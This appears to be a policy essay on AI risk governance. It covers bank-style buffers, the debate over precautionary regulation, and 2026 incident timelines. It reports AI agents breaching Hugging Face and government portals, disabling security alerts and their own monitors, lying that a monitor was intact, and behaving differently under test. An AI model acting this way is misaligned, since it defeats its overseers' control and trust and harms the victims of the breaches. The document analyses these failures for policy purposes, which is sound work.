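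They accept that financial stability improved, and they do not claim that the reforms failed. A very large cushion in each bank still absorbs losses that nobody predicted, so its name matters little for hedging. They criticize the countercyclical buffer mainly because it relies on officials' discretion. A standing rate answers part of that criticism, because banks then hold some buffer without officials having to make an unpopular decision in a boom.

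The criticism about links between firms is harder to answer. Separate cushions are reassuring if banks suffer losses at different times, but banks that have made the same bets will need their cushions at the same time. AI has the same weakness where many organisations rely on one model. A flaw in that model could disable a thousand hospitals on the same day, even if each had judged its own dependence acceptable.

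### A bank-style warning system for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, tries to apply the banking approach to AI systems that developers use internally. Mehta sees two gaps in current policy. Discovering a danger does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time can miss risks that build up across several companies. For instance, a method of bypassing one model's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere before any company has finished investigating it.

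His system has two layers. In Layer A, company staff, outside researchers and government testers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that an AI system is escaping control. A government clearinghouse sorts the reports and passes them to expert groups, which already have instructions for the first steps, such as disconnecting the AI system from the network. The clearinghouse also looks for patterns across companies.

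Layer B sets the strength of a developer's safeguards, using three measures:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** stands for how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many systems and people it can affect.
- **Cumulative red-team hours** count the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. An hour counts for less if the expert works for the developer or has limited access.
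- **The alignment robustness score** runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. His best estimates are 0.70 for its autonomy and 0.15 for its reach, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the top of each range instead, 0.85 and 0.25.

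| Measure | Result for the imaginary agent | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative red-team hours | 588 (from 1,680 hours worked) | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The agent enters the strictest tier only because information is missing, and it then fails to meet that tier's requirements for testing and robustness. The developer would have to restrict its network access, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

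For the whole industry, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, which would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It would track test results, progress on benchmarks, and the growth of compute-at-risk at the leading developers. Safeguards would tighten when the index rose quickly and relax when progress slowed. He also proposes a version of banks' living wills, in which developers plan how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model.

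As its full title says, this is an early warning and response system. Most of it works only if someone measures the right things, reports them honestly and persuades a public body to act. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the American agencies he has in mind can currently compel such reports. His use of the upper estimate comes closest to a hedge because it makes safeguards stricter when knowledge is poor, but it still requires someone to recognise how poor that knowledge is.

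The surge index also uses the design that bank regulators have been supplementing since Covid-19. It may miss the shared build-up it is meant to detect, because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. If every leading model became twice as autonomous, each would keep roughly the same score, and only the benchmarks and test results could reveal the change. Relaxing safeguards during a plateau is also questionable. Mehta may be right that rules which relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive politically, but models keep their existing abilities when progress pauses.

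Mehta acknowledges other limits of the comparison. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but there are no equivalent accounts for AI capability. Investors and trading partners constantly reprice a bank's risk, and nothing similar happens for AI developers. AI advances over weeks and months, so supervisors have less time to think than they do in a credit cycle. A central bank can lend to the system when banks' buffers run out, but nobody can provide an equivalent rescue after a misaligned AI has spread. Mehta also recognises that developers would try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks have done with risk weights. Regulators responded by barring banks from using their own models to lower their risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. Mehta would use standard scoring tables in a similar way.

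### What a standing buffer for AI could consist of

A euro of bank capital absorbs a euro of loss whether the cause is a housing crash, a fraud or a virus, so regulators can choose the size of the buffer without knowing what it will be for. AI safeguards lack this generality. Keeping a model off the internet, for example, makes it harder for the model to escape but doesn't protect against a user who asks it for help with a weapon. A standing buffer for AI would therefore have to combine several protections, each measured in its own unit.

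| Possible buffer | Who would hold it | Unit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and monitoring of all advanced models | Developers | Share of deployments covered | Models with published weights |
| Waiting period between training and release | Developers | Days | Harm during internal use |
| Insurance or a deposit to pay for damage | Developers | Money | Deaths, and losses above the sum held |
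| Ability to work without AI | Hospitals, power companies and other users | Hours of service | Attacks that also disable the manual systems |
| Investigators and reserved computing power | Governments | Staff and processor-hours | Harm that is complete before they can act |

Who holds a buffer matters as much as its size. A bank should hold the capital against its own loans because it suffers the first losses on them. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people with no connection to the developer, so hospitals and power companies need their own buffers in addition to the money and safeguards that developers hold.

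Hours of service may be the most practical unit, since an organisation can measure them by switching the AI off in an exercise. The buffer is large enough if

hours of service without the AI ≥ hours needed to restore or replace it.

If a hospital can manage for 24 hours without its AI system and a replacement takes 72, it is 48 hours short. A regulator can work this out without knowing whether a cyberattack, a faulty update or a government order will cause the shutdown. It could copy Estonia and require every hospital to be able to manage for a fixed number of hours, then raise that number for hospitals that come to rely on AI for more of their work.

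The other buffers would be harder to size. The Dutch central bank based its neutral rate partly on the €12 billion that the country's banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016. AI has no comparable record of losses, and a record of small incidents would be little help in estimating the damage from a catastrophe. Regulators could start with the damage in a moderately bad scenario, as some European authorities did, but a buffer of that size would only partly protect against the worst cases.

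The rule for releasing a bank buffer applies only partly to AI. In a banking crisis, regulators relax the buffer requirement so that banks keep lending. In an AI emergency, relaxing the isolation or monitoring of dangerous models would usually make matters worse, so those safeguards should stay in place. Releasing reserved computing power could help, because defenders could use it to search for software flaws or analyse an attack. Like a bank's capital, this computing power can be used before an emergency. A government could let researchers run work on it that they can interrupt at an hour's notice.

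## Objections to precaution when no concrete warning exists

Critics ask why governments should restrict AI before a concrete danger appears. Bank regulators can defend a standing capital buffer by pointing to past crises, even if they cannot say what will cause the next one, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Most of these critics attack the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm does not justify delaying protective measures. The rules differ so much that an argument against one may not apply to another.

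### Weak, cost-weighing and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment. It says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not specify which measures to take.

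In 2000, the European Commission adopted a version of the precautionary principle that takes costs into account. According to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), officials start with a scientific evaluation of the possible harm, then compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and choose a measure in proportion to the protection they want.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, says that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden, rather than the public. Sunstein writes in an article for the Cato Institute that strong precaution also applies to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. Under a strong rule, an AI developer would have to show that a model was acceptably safe before releasing it, whereas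 under a weak one the regulator might still have to make the case for stopping the release.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorts precautionary rules partly by what they require. One kind keeps an activity some distance below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, as Anthropic's old sixfold margin was meant to do. Another requires the best available safety technology. The strictest kind prohibits the activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

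### Every choice carries a risk

Sunstein, an American law professor, made the most influential attack on the strong version of the precautionary principle. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates risks too. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but delay good ones, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all," because a regulator who applied it to every risk would have to forbid the activity, forbid regulating it and forbid doing nothing.

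He argues that people think precaution gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and assume that nature is safer than new technology. Someone who worries about a model that can find software flaws may overlook the flaws that defenders would have used it to fix.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) gives the fullest reply. Sachs says that Sunstein based his definition of the principle on some of its most extreme formulations. In Sachs's version, a serious threat creates a presumption in favour of regulation, which the proponent of the activity can overcome. Legislators decide what the proponent must prove. They need not require proof of zero risk, and could ask only for proof that the benefits outweigh the costs. Until the proponent meets that standard,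 the default can be a warning or a partial restriction instead of a ban.

American law already requires companies in several fields, including drugs and pesticides, to supply evidence that a new product meets the legal standard before they can sell it. Sachs points out that these rules did not paralyse the regulators, and that the United States built the world's most innovative drug industry under them.

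His reply rebuts the charge of incoherence, because a presumption tells officials what to do when there are risks on both sides. It is a weaker answer to the objection that precaution itself does harm, since patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to count. The comparison with drugs also makes licensing AI look easier than it would be. A clinical trial measures roughly what the regulator wants to know, whereas developers struggle to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Requiring strong proof of safety could amount to a ban, while accepting weak proof might protect nobody. Sachs concedes that permit systems can be burdensome and open to political favouritism, and that an understaffed agency may give only the appearance of control, as American regulators did before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

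Sunstein would have regulators weigh all the risks together, but this too can produce a very wide range of estimates. For example, he discusses a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost about $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life saved. He also warned that the expense might drive people to private wells with even more arsenic, and Sachs doubts that anyone could have quantified that risk.

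Sunstein is more open to precaution than his reputation suggests. He calls the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible and says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. In a 2005 book he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which governments address the worst scenarios if the cost is not huge and the money is not needed for more pressing problems. Sachs objects that this leaves little room for precaution because preventing a catastrophe is nearly always expensive. That may be true of slowing climate change, but it is less true of screening DNA orders or keeping offline copies of essential software.

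### Probabilities without a foundation

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection reaches further than Sunstein's. They argue that if nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, even the version of precaution that weighs costs has no risk estimate to weigh them against. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their argument at length to answer it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability must rest on either a record of similar events, such as the car accidents that insurers use to set prices, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the published figures are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk speculative if it may be zero and research could settle the matter. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent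 chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war. Finally, they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes the distinction between speculative and ordinary risks. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Estimating the risk from AI is harder, but the AI Futures Project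 considers this a difference of degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, a risk that also lacks a precise model.

The AI Futures Project's main example is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic, while the other thought very bad outcomes were rare and the forecast rested on too many unproven assumptions. The project argues that the second camp treated deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

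One correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are correct. The group acknowledges this problem, citing the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and answers that it asks only for people's best judgment under uncertainty. The logical point doesn't depend on the correct alarm, because a government that ignores a risk for lack of a good estimate is acting as if the risk were zero.

How much the missing estimate matters depends on the price of the measure. A measure that removes a fraction e of the risk of a loss L, at a cost K, is worth taking if

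probability of the loss > K / (e × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that estimates of the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and that two measures would each remove a tenth of the risk. If the first costs $500 million, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05 per cent, so even the most optimistic forecaster should support it. If the second costs $50 billion, it is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 5 per cent, so the decision depends on which forecasters are right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against expensive restrictions but weak against cheap protection. Their own recommendations reflect this distinction, since they include many precautions that restrict nobody.

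### Who produces the evidence

Other critics want evidence of harm before governments regulate. In 2024 members of Congress from California opposed the state's SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and the governor called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed it. Requiring such evidence for every measure, however cheap, would rule out even the Rio version of the precautionary principle.

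In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the evidence is scarce partly because the companies that regulation would affect gather and hold much of it. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later read the document. Companies also pay for much of the outside research, and most computer science professors in one survey had at some time received money from large technology firms or worked for them.

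Some harms also leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record was one reason NASA neglected safety warnings.

Earlier industries used demands for proof to gain time. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 a physicist called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic steps. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay." "Always" is too strong, because Casper and colleagues chose these examples from dangers that turned out to be real, and the same demand would look wise in a collection of false alarms. Their history shows that interested parties can misuse a request for evidence, but not whether a particular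 request is unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register models or document their tests. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce some of the missing information. If legislators set the threshold for a process rule badly, a company will usually have to do unnecessary paperwork.

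They list fifteen measures of this kind, including outside risk assessments, reports on computing power, written shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. American states have since adopted several of them. Another of the fifteen would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, though none of the seven governments in their survey had adopted it by February 2025. Under this measure, a company with no records would look worse than its rivals, which would weaken the incentive to write nothing down.

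A developer might fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy want. Sunstein similarly suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

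Most of the fifteen measures, however, are forms of monitoring. Casper and colleagues give governments a good reason to look for danger before anyone has found it and weaken the option-value argument for delaying laws, but they do not show that governments should ban anything in the meantime.

### Cost and liberty

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three features:

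- It restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal procedure, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They also consider an intervention more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure, such as investment in resilience, would address the same risk. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they call American export controls on advanced chips modest. They most strongly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to prevent most people from obtaining dangerous AI capabilities.

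Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent material, and the basic techniques are widely known. To enforce AI nonproliferation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, perhaps even restrict access to capable models on developers' servers, and run a licensing system with continuing authority over releases. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether every new model would then need government approval, whether the government would control where AI researchers may travel, and where supporters would stop.

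Some history supports the objections to precaution. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

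The encryption case also slightly supports precaution, because it shows that governments can lift a mistaken restriction, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The first of the three features cannot count decisively against a measure when the harm would be irreversible, since people can prevent such harm only by anticipating it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes justified.

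The second feature fits misuse better than accidents. If a criminal uses a model to write a virus, the developer can say that someone else did the harm. OpenAI could not say this when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, and a rule requiring it to isolate such agents would have burdened the responsible party. The third feature concerns how a government acts, so a legislature that debates and enacts a licensing requirement in the usual way avoids that complaint.

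The AI Futures Project adds that few people, if any, want to ban open-weight models while leaving the large companies unrestricted. It expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and would focus restrictions on them, which makes the restrictions narrower for a time. But if open-weight models reach the same capabilities a few months later, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government that still wanted to keep most people from having those capabilities would face the same choice about publication.

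### Misdirected rules and protected incumbents

In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that precaution harms AI in ten ways. It defines the precautionary principle in its strong form, which puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Most of the ten harms arise because rules make development slower and more expensive, so people get fewer and worse products and pay more for them. ITIF prefers an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that most new technologies do more good than harm and add limits where necessary. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended a similar default under the name "permissionless innovation".

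These critics also argue that precautionary rules tend to be poorly targeted. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) criticises the risk-management rules that the European Union derived from the principle. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by expected risk and sets duties for each class. The paper argues that this approach suits older AI systems but not large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications.

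Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects to broad oversight of whole AI systems, whether or not anyone defends it as precaution. He argues that danger comes from particular capabilities and the people who can access them. He would consider identity checks for access to the most sensitive capabilities, like those banks run on customers, and would set clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. He wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible and fears that a few licensed verifiers would slow it down. AI companies would also pay those verifiers, as borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt.

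Rules aimed at uses and access work well against misuse through a developer's own service. They do little about a model whose weights are public, because nobody checks the identity of someone who runs a copy at home. They can also come too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so there was no customer to check or application to classify.

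Precaution can protect established firms. Businesses may invoke it against competitors, as Sunstein says European farmers did against American rivals who grew genetically modified crops. Compliance costs can also drive out small firms, even if nobody intends it. A licence costing $5 million a year would take 1 per cent of its revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but half from one that brings in $10 million.

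Legislators can reduce the second effect by exempting small companies from the main duties, as California did in SB 53, though a small company may also build a dangerous model. ITIF and AEI are right that precautionary rules are costly, but neither shows that the cost exceeds the harm the rules might prevent. For catastrophic harms, that comparison again requires probabilities that are not available.

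### Which hedges these objections reach

The objections were written mostly against restrictions, and hedging includes much else.

| Hedge | Does it stop people from using AI? | Who bears the burden? | Does the case for it need an estimate of AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Yes, for open-weight models | Developers and everyone who would have used the models | Yes |
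| Licence before release | Until the developer obtains it | Developers, especially small ones | Yes |
| Isolation and monitoring of advanced models | Only slightly | Developers | Less, because incidents have already occurred |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Suppliers and their customers | Very little, because people can misuse DNA without AI |
| Software repairs and manual backups in hospitals | No | Hospitals and taxpayers | Hardly at all, because outages have many causes |

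Bans and licences face every objection, so their supporters have to offer at least a rough probability, count the benefits that people would lose, and explain why less restrictive measures would not be enough.

Resilience measures avoid most of these objections because they do not restrict AI companies, but some still apply. A hospital that pays for manual backups has less money for nurses, which is an example of Sunstein's point about risks on every side. A law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders also burdens companies that have done nothing wrong, which is the second feature of an extraordinary intervention. That burden is acceptable because it is small and the benefit does not depend on a disputed forecast.

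For response capacity, the objections are mainly about timing. A power to shut down a model restricts nobody until officials use it, and by then they may be able to cite a demonstrated harm. If the legislature has defined the power beforehand, officials also don't need to bypass normal procedure to use it.

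## Whether dangers were detected in time in 2025 and 2026

Critics who want governments to wait for a concrete danger assume that it will become apparent early enough for them to act. There were enough incidents at AI companies in 2026 to check that assumption. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into computers without permission.

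### What happened and who noticed

The table lists the cases with the clearest dates, all in 2026. Where an entry starts with "by", it gives the latest possible date.

| Event | When it happened | When someone noticed | First disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A Google AI system commits a breach | May | By September | Confirmed in September | Unclear |
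| OpenAI's agents hack a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model makes a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | By 16 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent switches off security alerts | 3 October | By 20 October | 20 October | OpenAI |
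| An OpenAI agent removes its own monitor | 6 October | 6 October | 20 October | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face breach became public fastest, five days after it began, and it is the only case here that the victim is known to have noticed first. Australia's government heard about the Medicare hack 84 days after it happened. These cases were not unusual. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it.

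Some of these delays came after detection. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so anyone who looked could have noticed the posts. OpenAI already knew that its agents had been writing there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted on 5 September that it had not told the public, and Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that it had stayed quiet for weeks.

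OpenAI explained that the case resembled others it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months. Nine days later it disclosed that its agents had also dealt with American government websites in unexpected ways. The framework is voluntary, but it may have helped, since OpenAI disclosed both October cases within 17 days.

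### Six weeks of signs at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented case, and it was not a bolt from the blue. OpenAI's technical report describes several signs that its staff saw beforehand:

- **Around 26 May, 46 days before the breach.** An internal team saw an agent taking part in an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June, 14 days before.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
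- **5 July, six days before.** A second alert followed the failure of an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI detected the breach later than its victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the attack largely with its own AI, but it did not know whose agents were responsible and reported the intrusion to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and the next day it found they held credentials stolen from Hugging Face.

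California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says the company learned this from its own alert. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI also says that the alert did not at first point to Hugging Face, and that it confirmed the connection by comparing information with Hugging Face. No court has yet tested either account.

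California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was. If OpenAI's security staff handle hundreds of alerts a month and nearly all prove harmless, the one on 27 June may have looked routine. But the alert on 5 July is much harder to dismiss, because it led them to discover a serious compromise by the company's own agents.

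In terms of the chain of warning, people noticed the signs but misread them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. It also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is close to what the orthodox school would expect, because the people who held the important observation were low in the organisation.

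OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. If it is right, reformists can still draw the more practical lesson that the failure had a specific cause the company could correct. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its claim about the safeguards also reassures its customers, so the claim would be more credible if an outsider had checked it.

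METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the earlier signs. METR's findings do show how little time there was. The main message board used in the attack began on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within hours. About 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and by the afternoon of 11 July roughly 700 were taking part in the attack.

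Someone reading one message a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. Detection on this scale therefore has to be largely automatic, and METR relied heavily on AI agents it describes as often unreliable. Automatic monitoring also has to keep running. In the two October cases, agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. One of the two then told a programmer that it had not removed its monitor. OpenAI discovered that case on the day it happened, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

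### Warnings that came before release

Companies did better at recognising dangerous abilities before they sold a model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's warnings about cyber capability came in steps:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgment |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
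| 7 August | Cannot rule out that the unreleased Astra model is Critical |
| 1 September | Names GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |

OpenAI gave the first public warning about Astra 27 days before anyone outside the company received the model. Internal tests showed that its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, and OpenAI shelved the planned release. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, after judging it Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in self-improvement, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the company's safety report.

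These cases are successes for the reformists because in each one someone detected the danger while the developer could still decide who would get the model. As with successful military warnings, nobody can say how much harm the detection prevented.

A warning before release can still come after the harm. The main model behind the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents found unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploited them without a person guiding each step. That comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, although a Critical model must be able to do this to many such systems. On 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack began, OpenAI first said publicly that a model might be Critical.

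The breach also happened during a test of how dangerous the models were. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain the agents. Anthropic's three breaches occurred during cybersecurity tests as well. An evaluation can therefore give ample warning before a model's release but none before its first dangerous use, because that use may happen during the evaluation itself. This is another reason to isolate models before any test has shown them to be dangerous.

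### Measurements that ran out or arrived late

Some of the best instruments for tracking AI progress also reached their limits in 2026. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

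where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

To estimate the horizon h reliably, METR needs enough tasks long enough for the model to fail. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Suppose a model completes three quarters of eight-hour tasks and there are few good tasks longer than that. Its horizon is 24 hours if b is 1, and 72 hours if b is 0.5. The same test results can fit either value of b, and only longer tasks could show which is right.

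Bova and colleagues worried about this thin coverage at the top of the scale. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a successor with a 64-hour horizon eight months later, and METR could barely tell the two apart with its existing tasks. A developer who used time horizons to set a safety margin would have to extrapolate just when models are most capable. METR can add longer tasks, but it takes time to write them and to measure how long people need to complete them.

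In biology, by contrast, the most realistic test is too slow. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in a randomised trial, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. The trial resembles the safe stand-in that Karnofsky recommended. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without it, so the trial gave no sign that AI helped people to finish.

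The result offers limited reassurance because so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the success rate. Developers had also replaced the models the novices used by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The trial could show roughly how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, but a regulator deciding about a new model in 2026 would have had to guess how much had changed. A permanent team with a laboratory and a standing pool of volunteers could shorten the delay but not eliminate it, because the volunteers would still need weeks to do the work.

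More capable models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to a December 2026 OpenAI article cited in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026).

### Incidents that nobody has counted

A list of known incidents leaves out those nobody has detected and those a company has detected but not disclosed. The second group may be large. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. It is about four times the number on OpenAI's page in mid-October, although the state and the company may count incidents differently. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab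 has identified.

Incident counts also depend on how much each company publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail to be counted, so these figures don't show that its models misbehaved seven times as often. By October OpenAI was publishing many more incidents and looked worse as a result. A regulator who ranks companies by the incidents they disclose will penalize those that search for incidents most thoroughly.

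The earliest incident on OpenAI's page dates from January 2026. Models may have done nothing comparable in 2025, or there may have been earlier incidents that people missed because they didn't search the logs thoroughly enough.

It is also tempting to conclude that OpenAI became much faster at detection, since it took months to find many of the incidents from June and at most 17 days to find the two from October. But an incident from 3 October could be on a list published on 20 October only if someone had found it within 17 days. Suppose OpenAI takes 90 days on average to find an incident and is equally likely to find it on any day. Then the chance of finding it within t days is

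1 − e^(−t/90).

| Date of the incident | Share found by 20 October | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 72% | 46 days |
| 3 October | 17% | 8 days |

In this example, the October cases seem to be discovered almost six times as fast, even though detection has not improved. OpenAI's wider monitoring probably did help, but it will take until well into 2027 to learn how many October incidents it missed.

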